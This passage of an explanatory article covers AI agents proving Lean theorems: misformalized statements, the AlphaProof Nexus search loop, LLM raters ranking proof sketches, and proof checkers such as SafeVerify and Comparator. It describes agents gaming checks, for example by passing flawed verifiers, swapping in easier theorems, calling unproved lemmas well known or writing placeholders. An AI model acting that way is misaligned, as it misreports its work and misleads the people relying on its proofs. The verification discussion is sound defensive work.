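| Misunderstanding how Lean represents something | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" also covers the zero coefficients above a polynomial's degree |
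| Unstated convention | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N" without saying so |
| Error in repeating the problem | 15 | "At most" is missing from a later version of the problem |
| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | A bracket is in the wrong place |
| Mathematical mistake in the source | 1 | Problem 728 lacks an upper bound, which makes it trivial |

In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the source was clear and the mistake came from the translation. Some of these mistakes are hard to see without knowing Lean well. In the polynomial example, every coefficient above a polynomial's degree is 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfies the Lean condition. Any theorem that begins "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" would then be true simply because there are none. Lean's whole numbers cause similar trouble because they include 0 and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

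These counts cover only the errors that somebody noticed. To estimate the error rate, the maintainers audited a sample of 100 statements and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of the 14 differed slightly but were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, and only these could have given a solver undeserved credit.

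The sample came from statements not labelled as open problems, and 43 of the 100 were sanity checks or basic facts about definitions. The rate could well be higher for open research problems, because they are more complicated and have no known proof to reveal a mistake.

### Finding the mistakes

The maintainers require people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution. They also encourage contributors to include facts that each new definition should satisfy, much like the OEIS test lemmas. More than a third of the repository's statements are tests or basic facts of this kind. If someone disproves an easy special case that mathematicians know to be true, the definition is probably wrong.

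The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof and other systems on the repository, trying both to prove and to disprove its statements. The results mostly reveal misformalizations, so the runs are useful even when they solve no open problems. An unexpectedly short proof of a famous conjecture is therefore a reason to reread the statement. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of problem 918, which helped the maintainers discover that a 1968 paper had said "at most" where a 1969 paper and the website did not.

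A mistake in the formal statement does not always invalidate the proof. The Lean version of problem 124 originally contained an extra assumption by mistake, but the AI prover Aristotle never used it, so its proof also holds without that assumption.

Running a prover is a good way to find statements that a mistake has made easy or false. It is much less likely to reveal a statement that has become a different hard problem, as happened with half of the faulty statements in the audit. For those, someone has to compare the Lean statement with the source. The maintainers use Gemini and other tools to flag possible discrepancies, and researchers have trained models to score how closely a formal statement matches an informal one. Jiang and colleagues observe that such a score may reduce the work of reviewing but does not establish that the two statements mean the same thing. When Adamczewski and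 Bloom needed 18 statements that the repository lacked, they generated them with AI, and Bloom checked each one against the original problem.

Settling the statement before anyone has a proof also helps, because the solver then can't adjust the problem to fit the solution. In 2026 mathematicians confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps, by proving a statement that was already in Formal Conjectures. OpenAI likewise used the repository's existing statement for its Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, changing only such things as imports and notation.

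## The basic search loop

Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions of their agent, A to D. Agent A, the simplest, needs only a language model, the Lean compiler and a short program that passes text between them in a loop. The other three add parts to the loop. They ran Agent D, the full-featured version, on the Erdős and OEIS problems.

### How agent A works

Agent A runs several identical workers, called subagents, in parallel, all starting from the same Lean file. Each subagent works in episodes, each a single conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tsoukalas and colleagues give the procedure in about twenty lines of pseudocode, which amount to these steps.

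1. Start a new conversation with the model and show it the prompt and the current file.
2. Let the model reason and then request an edit, by naming a passage in the file and the text that should replace it.
3. Make the edit, compile the file and send Lean's reply to the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model ends the conversation.
5. Validate the file, which means checking that it compiles and that the theorem is still the original one. If validation fails, restore the file from the start of the episode.
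6. If the file is valid and contains no `sorry`, return it as the proof and stop all the other subagents.
7. If a `sorry` remains, have the model summarize what it learned in a comment in the file. Go back to step 1 with that file, unless the budget has run out.

The subagents share no files, lemmas or notes. Two may prove the same lemma, but a bad idea in one can't spread to the others. Running several helps because the search is partly random, so one subagent may find a proof that another misses.

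The paper gives no limit on edits per episode for agent A, so anyone rebuilding it has to choose one. Agent D stops at 90 edits. The team ran Lean 4.27 in isolated containers and validated files with SafeVerify, a public tool. They tested agent A with 100 independent attempts at each problem, using one subagent per attempt and a cutoff of 48 hours.

### Why the compiler's replies help

Suppose a proof includes the step "a · b = a · c, so b = c". The step is wrong if a is 0, which is easy to overlook in a long argument. A model might write the step in Lean like this.

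```lean
example (a b c : ℕ) (h : a * b = a * c) : b = c := by
  refine Nat.eq_of_mul_eq_mul_left ?_ h
  omega
```

The second line uses a library theorem that cancels a common factor if the factor is positive. `?_` stands for the missing proof of that condition, so the remaining goal is 0 < a. Nothing in the file rules out a = 0, so `omega` fails and Lean reports an error on the third line.

The reply identifies the step that failed and what remains to be proved. The model can then look for a reason why a is positive, handle a = 0 separately, or abandon the approach. If it had written the step in words, it would have received no such reply, and it could have built the rest of the proof on the mistake or defended the step when questioned.

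*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) measured how much this feedback matters. The benchmark has 341 theorems from advanced mathematics courses and similar sources, with the statements already in Lean. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 1.3% when they had to write a complete proof in one reply, without tools. When they could edit, compile and revise, they solved 71% and 64%.

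The loop also gave the models more attempts and a way to search Mathlib, so the researchers removed tools separately on a sample of 72 tasks.

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 43–44 | 36–38 |
| No Mathlib search tool | 44 | 35 |
| No way to run Lean | 4 | 1 |

Without feedback from Lean, the models could still edit files, search and keep working, but they solved almost nothing. The experiment shows that this feedback is essential for writing correct Lean. It provides less evidence about finding new mathematical ideas, because the theorems all have known proofs.

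Feedback is also more useful than extra attempts from scratch. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 100 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. With 20 independent attempts per problem and no feedback, each model solved about 5%. They then built an agent one component at a time, and the largest improvement came from showing the model its previous attempt together with Lean's error messages.

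### Why only the file passes to the next episode

Each new episode starts without the earlier conversation. The model sees only the prompt and the file, including any comments from earlier episodes.

The pattern comes from Geoffrey Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (2025), a blog post about writing software with AI. Huntley named the technique after a character in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form, it is a single line of shell script that gives a coding agent the same prompt over and over. The agent learns what earlier runs did by reading the project's files. According to Dex's *A Brief History of Ralph* (2026), the technique went viral in the last weeks of 2025, shortly before Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems.

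Huntley starts afresh because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text, its context window, and performs worse as the window fills up. A long proof search produces a huge amount of text, most of it failed edits and error messages. *Compile to Compress* (2026), a paper on using Lean's output to correct proofs, also identifies growing context as a limit on earlier feedback methods.

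In agent A, a lemma proved in episode 3 is still in the file in episode 300. The model can use it without a record of how many attempts it took to prove. A failed approach is recorded only if the model describes it in a comment.

The comments are also a weak point, because Lean does not check them. If the model wrongly writes that an approach cannot work, later episodes of that subagent may never try it. Useful notes can also be lost, because restoring the previous file after a failed validation deletes everything from that episode.

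Short notes seem to work better than a longer record. Requena and colleagues compared an agent that saw its last five attempts in full with one that kept its own notes. The agent with notes proved 7% more theorems on average and cost 20% less. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a more structured system, in which a separate proof plan records the state of the whole project and each call to a model handles one small task.

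Some models gain more than others from working past a single context window. In the tests by Arnal and colleagues, the program summarized the conversation when the window was nearly full and let the model continue. This raised Gemini 3.7 Flash from 96 solved tasks to 179. GPT-6 Astra solved 281, all within its first window.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran agent D with only one worker, which picked its starting file from a pool of earlier sketches instead of continuing from its own latest file. This version did worse than agent A, so the pool seems useful only when several workers share it.

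### What the prompt asks for

Agent A's prompt fits on one page and contains no hints about any particular problem. The paper prints the prompt without explaining each of the instructions, but their likely purposes are fairly clear.

| Instruction to the model | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| End each session with a file that compiles | A broken file fails validation, and the session's work disappears |
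| Write findings, plans and partial solutions as comments | The next session cannot see the conversation |
| Use the tools exhaustively and do not put off formalization | Each session could produce a plan and leave the proof to the next |
| When stuck, try special cases, generalizations and variants | The model could keep repeating the same attack on the main theorem |
| Prefer clever arguments to brute-force casework | Long case analyses can take many edits without explaining why the theorem holds |
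| Stay persistent, even if the problem may be open | The model could recognize an unsolved problem and give up |
| Add no imports, and edit only between the markers | The model could break the file's links to Mathlib or change the theorem |

To encourage persistence, the prompt mentions George Dantzig, who solved two famous open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. It also includes an instruction to work "as if there is no next session", although another session usually follows.

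The ban on imports prevents a common error. Requena and colleagues found that bad imports caused 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's, compared with about 1% or less for two Claude models. The Gemini models often tried to load parts of older Mathlib versions or files that did not exist. In agent A, the system loads Mathlib automatically, so the model does not need to write imports.

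Agents do not always follow instructions. Huntley reports that Claude tended to write placeholder code, which compiles but does nothing useful, and sometimes did so even after he forbade it in capital letters. Lean's `sorry` allows the same shortcut, and many of agent D's failed sketches left the whole difficulty in a single unproved lemma.

Huntley's remedy is to run more loops that find the placeholders and replace them. That is reasonable for ordinary software, where someone usually knows how to write the missing part, but the missing part of an open problem may be an idea nobody has had. Lean does provide a much better stopping rule than software tests, because a validated Lean file without `sorry` proves the stated theorem, while a program can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing.

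### The result that surprised the team

The team chose agent D for the large run because it had done well on competition problems and simple loops had not. To their surprise, agent A later proved all nine of the Erdős statements that agent D had solved. The extra components were therefore not needed for any of the nine, although agent A's total on the full set of 353 remains unknown.

The team attributes agent A's success to compiler feedback and to rapid improvement in language models. Their tests with smaller models support the second explanation. They ran the same loop with Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, making 100 attempts at each of the nine problems with a 24-hour limit, and neither model solved any.

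Requena and colleagues also found that stronger models benefit more from a loop. The models they tested performed about equally badly on their own, but inside the same agent, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models.

### Do simple loops match elaborate provers?

Results from other 2026 work are mixed. Most of it tests provers on known theorems, and Jiang and colleagues warn that scores for different provers are often not directly comparable because they use different libraries, budgets and ways of counting success.

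Requena and colleagues compared their agent, AxProverBase, with published results for more complex systems. It solved 54.7% of PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean. Hilbert, which repeatedly breaks a theorem into smaller goals and uses a specialized Lean prover, solved 55.9%. AxProverBase used about 4 million tokens (units of text that models process) per problem, compared with about 1.9 billion for Hilbert.

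But Seed-Prover 1.5, which combines many more techniques, solved 87.9%. It also solved 33% of a set of difficult algebra problems, compared with 24% for AxProverBase. It had ten days of computing on a specialized chip for each problem, so some of its advantage may come from using more computation.

Several teams have replaced specialized provers with general coding agents. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), for example, connects Anthropic's Claude Code to a set of Lean tools. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) compares such agents on 183 proofs about computer programs. Claude Code with basic Lean tools solved 136, slightly more than the 132 solved by the specialized prover Aristotle. Numina-Lean-Agent solved 159 with the help of a better library search, a tool that drafts proofs in words and another model it can query for ideas.

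The details of a simple loop can matter too. Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 341 tasks, and it solved 211 in their own simpler loop and 218 in Claude Code. It solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code. In 18 of these, both versions followed the same mathematical approach, but the simpler loop stopped before finishing. Agent A's instructions about persistence and its automatic restarts should reduce this kind of failure.

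General agents and trained provers can also work together. In *AIProver* (2026), a coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex plans the work, breaks it into parts and judges the results, but leaves writing Lean and searching for proofs to a model trained for those tasks.

A model trained specifically to prove theorems in Lean can also run the loop itself. The model described in *daVinci-Prover* (2026) works much like agent A, editing a file, reading Lean's output and revising until a complete proof passes.

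## Adding a trained prover and a ranked pool of attempts

Agents B, C and D extend agent A's loop in two ways. One addition is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's earlier prover, which the language model can use to prove a single goal. The other is a shared pool of proof sketches. Another language model ranks the unfinished sketches, and the subagents continue the more promising ones.

| Agent | AlphaProof | Ranked pool | Runs per problem in the comparison |
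|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 100 attempts with one subagent each |
| B | Yes | No | 100 attempts with one subagent each |
| C | No | Yes | 10 attempts with ten subagents each |
| D | Yes | Yes | 10 attempts with ten subagents each |

The four agents cover every combination of the two additions, so Tsoukalas and colleagues could compare the effect of each. Agent A eventually solved the same nine Erdős statements as agent D, so on those problems the additions affected only cost, speed and reliability.

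### AlphaProof as a tool for single goals

Gemini receives the whole Lean file, including the plan and comments, and can rewrite any part between the markers. AlphaProof receives one goal with the facts available for proving it, and searches for a sequence of tactics that closes it. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. For each position in a proof, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean, and every tactic that works leads to a new position. Each pass through the tree to an unexplored position is called a simulation.

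A search can end in a proof, a disproof or neither. To disprove a goal, AlphaProof tries to prove its negation. During training, the system randomly assigned it to prove or disprove each statement, so it practised both. The even-number theorem from earlier gives simple examples of a proof and a disproof.

| Goal | Expected result | What the model can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Given m = 2 * a and n = 2 * b, prove m + n = 2 * (a + b) | Proof | Keep the proof and move on |
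| Given the same facts, prove m + n = 2 * (a * b) | Disproof (try a = 1 and b = 2) | Change the plan |
| Prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | Neither | Split the goal or look for another approach |

The last goal is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

A sketch with an impossible gap still compiles, so without a disproof from AlphaProof, the model could work on a false goal for many episodes. Disproving an intermediate goal shows that the plan fails as written, but it does not refute the theorem. Finding neither a proof nor a disproof is much less informative, because the goal may be true but difficult, false with no easy counterexample, or just beyond the search limit.

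That limit is typically 400 simulations per goal, with a time limit as well. Hubert and colleagues used 4,000 simulations when tracking AlphaProof's progress on competition problems, but they found that the fully trained version needed only about 300 to solve roughly 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry. A search of 400 simulations can therefore handle some fairly hard steps.

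AlphaProof also has a mode that uses much more computing. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not use it, preferring to devote their computing to the language model. In this mode, a language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, and AlphaProof trains on them before and while attempting the original. Each of the three problems AlphaProof solved at the 2024 olympiad took two to three days of this training. On the set of past olympiad problems, the training raised the success rate from 43.7% to 58.3%, but the computing per problem rose from 12 hours to 500 days on one of Google's AI chips.

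AlphaProof alone, using its tree search with about 64 chip-hours per statement, solved none of the nine Erdős statements that agent D had solved. In agent D, Gemini has to find intermediate claims that are easy enough for AlphaProof to prove.

A system can also do without a trained prover. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses only general-purpose language models and keeps a structured record of goals and plans. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent proved the same nine statements.

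### What happens to the goals

During an episode, agent D's language model can make up to 90 edits and call AlphaProof up to five times. In the paper's pseudocode, AlphaProof tries every open goal in the file on each call, so five calls can cover many more than five goals.

Much of the prompt covers how to prepare goals for AlphaProof. The model must split even straightforward steps into simple subgoals, and must not leave a single `sorry` where the argument needs several steps. It must also remove irrelevant hypotheses from a goal before marking it with `sorry`. This probably helps because AlphaProof receives only the goal and its hypotheses, and each unnecessary fact adds useless tactics to try. But removing a hypothesis that the proof needs can make the goal false. For example, m + n = 2 * (a + b) no longer follows without n = 2 * b.

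At the end of the episode, agent D sends any remaining goals to AlphaProof. If AlphaProof proves them all, the file goes to final validation. Otherwise the sketch enters the pool, along with a record of what AlphaProof achieved on each goal. Later prompts include this record, so another subagent can see where the attempt got stuck.

Different subagents often produce the same goal, so agent D keeps a shared cache of results. It looks up each goal by a fingerprint computed from the goal's exact statement and hypotheses. If AlphaProof has already proved or disproved that goal for another sketch, agent D reuses the result. The same claim with one extra hypothesis counts as a new goal, so removing irrelevant hypotheses should also produce more matches.

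LEAP shares work between attempts more systematically than Agent D does. It stores each goal once, in a graph that records the plans for proving it and the lemmas each plan needs, so a lemma proved for one plan is available to every other plan that uses it. Agent D's cache covers goals that went to AlphaProof, so a lemma that Gemini proved on its own probably reaches another subagent only if that subagent continues the sketch containing it or sees the sketch as an example.

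### An example run on problem 125

Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate the process with a run on problem 125, the question about sums of numbers with restricted digits in base 3 and base 4. Agent D first reduces the theorem to four goals, and AlphaProof proves three of them. The agent then completes the proof by splitting the fourth into lemmas and proving them all.

| Stage | Still unproved |
|---|---|
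| Starting file | The theorem |
| First plan | Four goals |
| After AlphaProof's proofs | One goal |
| Revised plan | Several lemmas |
| Finished proof | Nothing |

The number of gaps rose twice before the proof was complete. After AlphaProof had proved three of the four goals, the file had one gap, the same number as at the start. Calling the proof three-quarters finished at that point would also be misleading, because the fourth goal could have contained nearly all of the difficulty. In this run the fourth goal could be broken up further, but neither the agent nor Lean could have determined that in advance.

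### Why evolutionary search needs a score

Agent D takes several components from AlphaEvolve, which can identify its better programs by measuring their results. Lean provides no such score for an unfinished proof. Two sketches can both compile and contain `sorry` even when one is almost finished and the other is hopeless.

Counting the gaps would not solve this problem, as the run on problem 125 illustrates. A search that favored fewer gaps would penalize the agent for breaking a hard goal into easier ones. Among unfinished files, it would score those with a single `sorry` highest, including the untouched starting file.

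Even a numerical score is of little use if every variant gets the same one. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports an experiment with Korenblum's constant, a number from complex analysis whose exact value is unknown. The experiment started from a Lean proof of the bound 0.3554 and scored each variant by the bound it proved. An evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve, using Claude Opus 4.7, produced 103 variants over 100 generations. Of these, 88 were valid but proved the same bound as the original, and the other 15 failed. The model made only cosmetic changes and never tried a different proof structure.

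That was one run, and the model could not use any tools while writing. Agent D's subagents can make dozens of edits and see Lean's response to each before their sketch enters the pool. They are therefore more likely to produce variants that differ in substance, but agent D still needs a way to rank them.

It solves this by having language model raters compare the sketches. The raters use Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is faster and cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that writes the proofs. They work continuously alongside the subagents, each ranking seven sketches at a time from best to worst, with ties allowed.

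The rating prompt lists three main criteria in order of importance. The first is whether the strategy could work for the full theorem, as opposed to a special case or a brute-force calculation. The second is the quality of the gaps, which may be routine technical steps but not the proof's central insight. The third is logical correctness, perhaps ranked last because Lean has already checked the completed steps. The prompt also includes a warning not to treat a goal as bad just because AlphaProof failed to prove it.

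### Turning rankings into ratings

Each ranking covers only seven sketches, while the pool may hold many more. Agent D combines the rankings with a Plackett-Luce model, a statistical model of rankings that gives each sketch a positive number called its strength. The chance that a sketch comes first is its strength divided by the total strength of all the sketches in that ranking. The same rule applies to second place among the remaining sketches, and so on.

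Suppose three sketches have strengths of 6, 3 and 1. The strongest comes first with probability 6/10. If it does, the sketch with strength 3 comes second with probability 3/4. The chance of the order 6, 3, 1 is therefore 6/10 × 3/4, or 45%. Agent D has to start from the raters' rankings and find the strengths that best explain them.

It then converts each strength to an Elo rating, a scale best known from chess:

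Elo = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀(strength)

A strength of 1 gives a rating of 1200, and each tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points. The chance that one sketch ranks above another is its strength divided by the sum of their strengths. A sketch rated 1520 has a strength of about 6.3 and one rated 1480 has a strength of about 5.0, so a 40-point lead gives the first about a 56% chance of ranking higher.

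A sketch that has appeared in few rankings has an uncertain strength. Agent D therefore estimates a probability distribution for each sketch's strength and computes the rating from the average of 1,000 random samples. To choose which sketches to compare next, it draws one random value from each distribution, picks the sketch with the highest value, and repeats this until it has made seven picks. Strong sketches often win these draws, but a sketch with an uncertain strength can win too. If the same sketch wins more than once, agent D fills the spare places with the sketches whose strengths are most uncertain. The raters therefore spend most of their work on sketches that are probably good or that they have hardly assessed.

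### Choosing which sketch to continue

If every subagent continued the top-rated sketch, they would all be stuck if its approach was a dead end. Agent D balances the ratings against how often the subagents have already tried each sketch. It considers only the 64 sketches with the highest ratings and rescales their ratings to run from 0 to 1. Each sketch then receives a score:

score = q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1)

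Here q is the rescaled rating, v is the number of visits to this sketch (times subagents have started from it), and V is the total number of visits to all 64 sketches. The square root applies only to V. The second term is a bonus for sketches with few visits. The team calls the rule P-UCB, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". When V is 100, √V is 10 and the rule gives scores like these.

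| Sketch | q | v | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling rating, never visited | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Lowest rating of the 64, never visited | 0.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Highest rating, visited once | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Highest rating, visited nine times | 1.0 | 9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The unvisited sketch with a middling rating scores more than twice as high as the favorite with nine visits. Once V is above 100, any unvisited sketch among the 64 scores higher than every visited one, whatever their ratings. Ratings then mainly determine which sketches make the top 64 and which one is chosen among sketches with similar numbers of visits.

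The cutoff can exclude a good idea that has a low rating. A sketch in 65th place gets no bonus, however few visits it has had, so the search doesn't continue it unless its rating improves or the ratings of higher-ranked sketches fall. This could happen to an unusual approach that the raters find unconvincing, although the rating prompt calls for a variety of strategies.

AlphaProof uses a similar formula to decide which tactic to explore next within a single goal. Its bonus also depends on the network's estimate of how promising the tactic is, whereas agent D gives the same bonus to all sketches with the same number of visits.

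The chosen sketch becomes the starting file for a new episode. The prompt also includes feedback from two other sketches in the pool and a randomly chosen instruction, for example to break up the unsolved goals, combine earlier ideas or try something completely new. The new sketch joins the pool if it compiles and leaves the theorem unchanged. The raters then assess it along with the others.

### What the highest-rated failures looked like

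Top-rated sketches from failed runs often left the whole difficulty in one lemma that restated the theorem. For Goldbach's conjecture, such a sketch could look like this:

```lean
theorem key (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 2 * n := by
  sorry

theorem goldbach (m : ℕ) (hm : 2 < m) (he : Even m) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = m := by
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := he
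  obtain ⟨p, q, hp, hq, h⟩ := key n (by omega)
  exact ⟨p, q, hp, hq, by omega⟩
```

The file compiles, and the proof of `goldbach` has no gap of its own. But `key` is the same conjecture with the even number written as 2 * n, so it is just as hard to prove. This is easy to see here. In a research problem, the lemma may involve new definitions and several pages of preparation, and it can take real work to recognize that it is as hard as the original theorem.

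This failure is hard to tell from progress. The run on problem 125 also reached a stage with one goal left, and that goal turned out to be manageable. AlphaProof's results do not separate the two cases either, because AlphaProof can fail to prove a useful lemma as easily as a restated conjecture.

The prompts for both models were meant to prevent this. The raters were instructed to reject sketches that left out the central insight and to treat circular reasoning as a serious flaw, but such sketches still ranked highest.

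One possible reason is that the pool had nothing better. One sketch always ranks first, even if all seven are useless. The ratings are also relative, since doubling every strength would leave the model's predictions unchanged. A high rating therefore shows only that the raters preferred a sketch to others for the same problem, and the sketch may still be far from a proof.

The raters may also have misjudged the sketches. Tsoukalas and colleagues say the raters assessed the plausibility of the remaining goals, along with clarity and novelty. Plausibility is a poor guide to difficulty. Most mathematicians believe Goldbach's conjecture, so a lemma equivalent to it is highly plausible, but nobody knows how to prove it. A rater that checks whether the remaining goal is probably true can therefore approve a sketch that makes no progress. To detect progress, it would also have to assess whether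 the goal is easier to prove than the theorem, which is much harder to judge without knowing a proof.

The other flaw the team found, an unproved lemma falsely labelled as an established result, could easily mislead a rater. The rating prompt allows a gap if it is a standard step, and a comment calling a lemma well known makes it look like one. Lean ignores comments, and AlphaProof can expose the lemma only if it is false and a short search can find a disproof. If the lemma is true but unproved, AlphaProof fails, and the raters have been told not to penalize that failure.

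The failed runs alone are not enough to judge the ratings, because the team sampled only unsolved problems, which excludes every case where the ratings led to a proof. Agent D solved problems 125 and 138 more cheaply than agent B, which has AlphaProof but no pool, so a ranked pool can help when it contains a workable plan. Mathematicians could test whether the raters overlook better sketches by ranking the sketches in some failed pools without seeing the ratings.

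When LEAP's agent proposes to split a goal into lemmas, Lean first checks that the lemmas together imply the goal. A language model then reviews whether they are relevant, make the problem easier and offer a plausible route to a complete proof. If not, the agent tries another plan. Kung and colleagues added this review because an agent without it can keep expanding plans whose lemmas are no simpler than the original goal. Unlike agent D's raters, LEAP's reviewer can reject every plan it sees, but it is also a language model and can make the same mistakes about what is easier.

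Searching Mathlib gives firmer evidence about whether a reference was invented. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) describes a tool that drafts a proof plan in words and searches Mathlib for theorems that could support each step. A judge decides whether the library can support the whole plan. If it can't, the judge identifies the steps that failed, for example because a theorem was missing, and the tool revises the plan. A check like this could flag a supposedly standard lemma that has no match in Mathlib. But it would also flag genuine theorems that nobody has formalized yet and any new lemma that an open problem requires.

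## Checking that the output proves the stated theorem

A successful run of AlphaProof Nexus ends with a Lean file that has no `sorry`. Before anyone studies the proof, a checker has to confirm that the file proves the theorem in the original input.

According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide in the Lean Language Reference, a file that compiles without errors or warnings is normally good enough when mathematicians write their own proofs. Honest authors make mistakes, which Lean catches, but they don't try to get around the system. The guide recommends stricter checks for possibly malicious code, a category in which it includes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

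A language model can exploit a flawed proof check without bad intentions. AlphaProof Nexus keeps editing a file until it passes, so it will stop at a false proof if the check accepts one. False proofs would make up a larger share of the results on open problems, because real proofs of them are rare. Suppose a flawed check accepted a false proof for 1% of the problems that the agent couldn't solve. On the 353 Erdős statements, that would add three or four false successes to the nine real ones, so about a quarter of the announced results would be wrong. On an easier set of the same size, where the agent really solved 300 problems, the same flaw would add less than one false success on average.

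### What the checker has to confirm

A strict checker starts from a trusted copy of the statement, which the agent can't edit, and confirms four things about the submitted file.

1. The theorem is identical to the one in the trusted copy.
2. Every definition that the statement depends on is unchanged. If `lowerDensity` stood for some other quantity in problem 125, the theorem would look the same but mean something else.
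3. The proof uses no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, either directly or through a lemma.
4. The kernel accepts the whole proof when it checks it again, separately from the session that produced it.

The third check has to cover lemmas because Lean's editor puts a mark of approval beside any theorem whose own proof is complete. In the Goldbach sketch from the previous section, `goldbach` would get this mark even though it relies on the unproved lemma `key`. The following command shows that a proof is missing.

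```lean
#print axioms goldbach
```

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, including those that enter through lemmas. Lean treats each `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, so an incomplete proof would have `sorryAx` in its list. A complete proof should list no axioms other than Lean's three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

| Axiom | What it asserts |
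|---|---|
| `propext` | Two propositions that imply each other are equal |
| `Quot.sound` | When we group objects by a relation, related objects become equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction |
| `Classical.choice` | If a type has at least one member, we can pick one, even without a rule for finding it |

Mathematicians use all three principles routinely. Any other axiom is an extra assumption, and the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption.

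The restriction also excludes some legitimate proofs. Lean can run a long calculation as compiled code much faster than the kernel can, but the kernel then accepts the result without checking it, so the proof depends on an additional axiom. According to the Lean Language Reference, this is generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics, but unrestricted use can produce invalid proofs. Both checkers described below reject such proofs, so an agent settling a large finite case by calculation has to find a form that the kernel can check.

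The fourth check replays the proof to guard against errors outside the kernel. While Lean compiles a file, tactics and other code run alongside the kernel, and a bug in Lean's record-keeping could leave a step unchecked. In a replay, the kernel rechecks every finished definition and proof.

### SafeVerify and Comparator

Tsoukalas and colleagues used SafeVerify, which compares two compiled files. One contains the target theorem with its `sorry`, and the other is the agent's submission. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify first replays both files through the kernel. It then checks that every declaration in the target reappears in the submission with the same name, kind and type, that the bodies of finished definitions match, and that the submission uses only the permitted axioms.

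It works on files that Lean has already compiled, so it can't protect the computer during compilation, when Lean may run arbitrary code from the file. Its documentation therefore suggests compiling in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this with Docker containers.

Agent A runs SafeVerify after every episode. Agent D runs it only on files with no gaps left and gives unfinished sketches a lighter check. The lighter check matters because Agent D's subagents share their sketches. If a sketch replaced the stated theorem with an easier one, the raters could rate it highly, and other subagents might then use many episodes extending it.

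Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator for FrontierMath Erdős. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, maintains Comparator and originally built it for the AIMO competitions, in which entrants' AI systems solve mathematics problems. The Lean Language Reference calls it the "gold standard". Comparator compiles the trusted statement and the submission separately, each in a sandbox, and exports both as plain data. It then compares the statements and the definitions behind them, checks the axioms and replays the proof, all outside the sandbox.

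For the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom also gave the model one container to work in and ran Comparator in a second, which had a clean copy of Lean. Neither container had network access. Only the submission's source code passed from the first to the second, so nothing the model did to its own copy of Lean or Mathlib could affect the verdict.

| | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the theorem and definitions with a trusted version | Yes | Yes |
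| Allows only the three standard axioms | Yes, by default | Yes, as configured for FrontierMath Erdős |
| Compiles the submission in its own sandbox | No, the user has to arrange this | Yes |
| Replays the proof through the kernel | The submitted file, but not its imports | The submitted file and its imports |
| Can add a second, independent kernel | Not a documented option | Yes |

The difference over imports probably matters little for AlphaProof Nexus. Its agents are not allowed to add imports, so the library code comes from the user's input file and not from the language model.

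Neither tool can check whether an answer the solver fills in, such as the True or False in problem 125, is meaningful. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, such solutions always need an additional verifier, possibly a human.

### Bugs found in the kernel in 2026

A proof that passes Comparator is only as reliable as Lean's logic, its kernel, Comparator, the sandbox, and the operating system and hardware they run on. A person must also have read the trusted statement and checked that it says what the mathematician meant. Of the software, the kernel got the most scrutiny in 2026, and people using AI found several soundness bugs in it, which are bugs that let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to "prove" anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

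Patrick Hulin found the first of that summer's bugs with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and a release on 22 July fixed it. According to the release notice, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug could only matter when the untrusted code ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so it was not affected.

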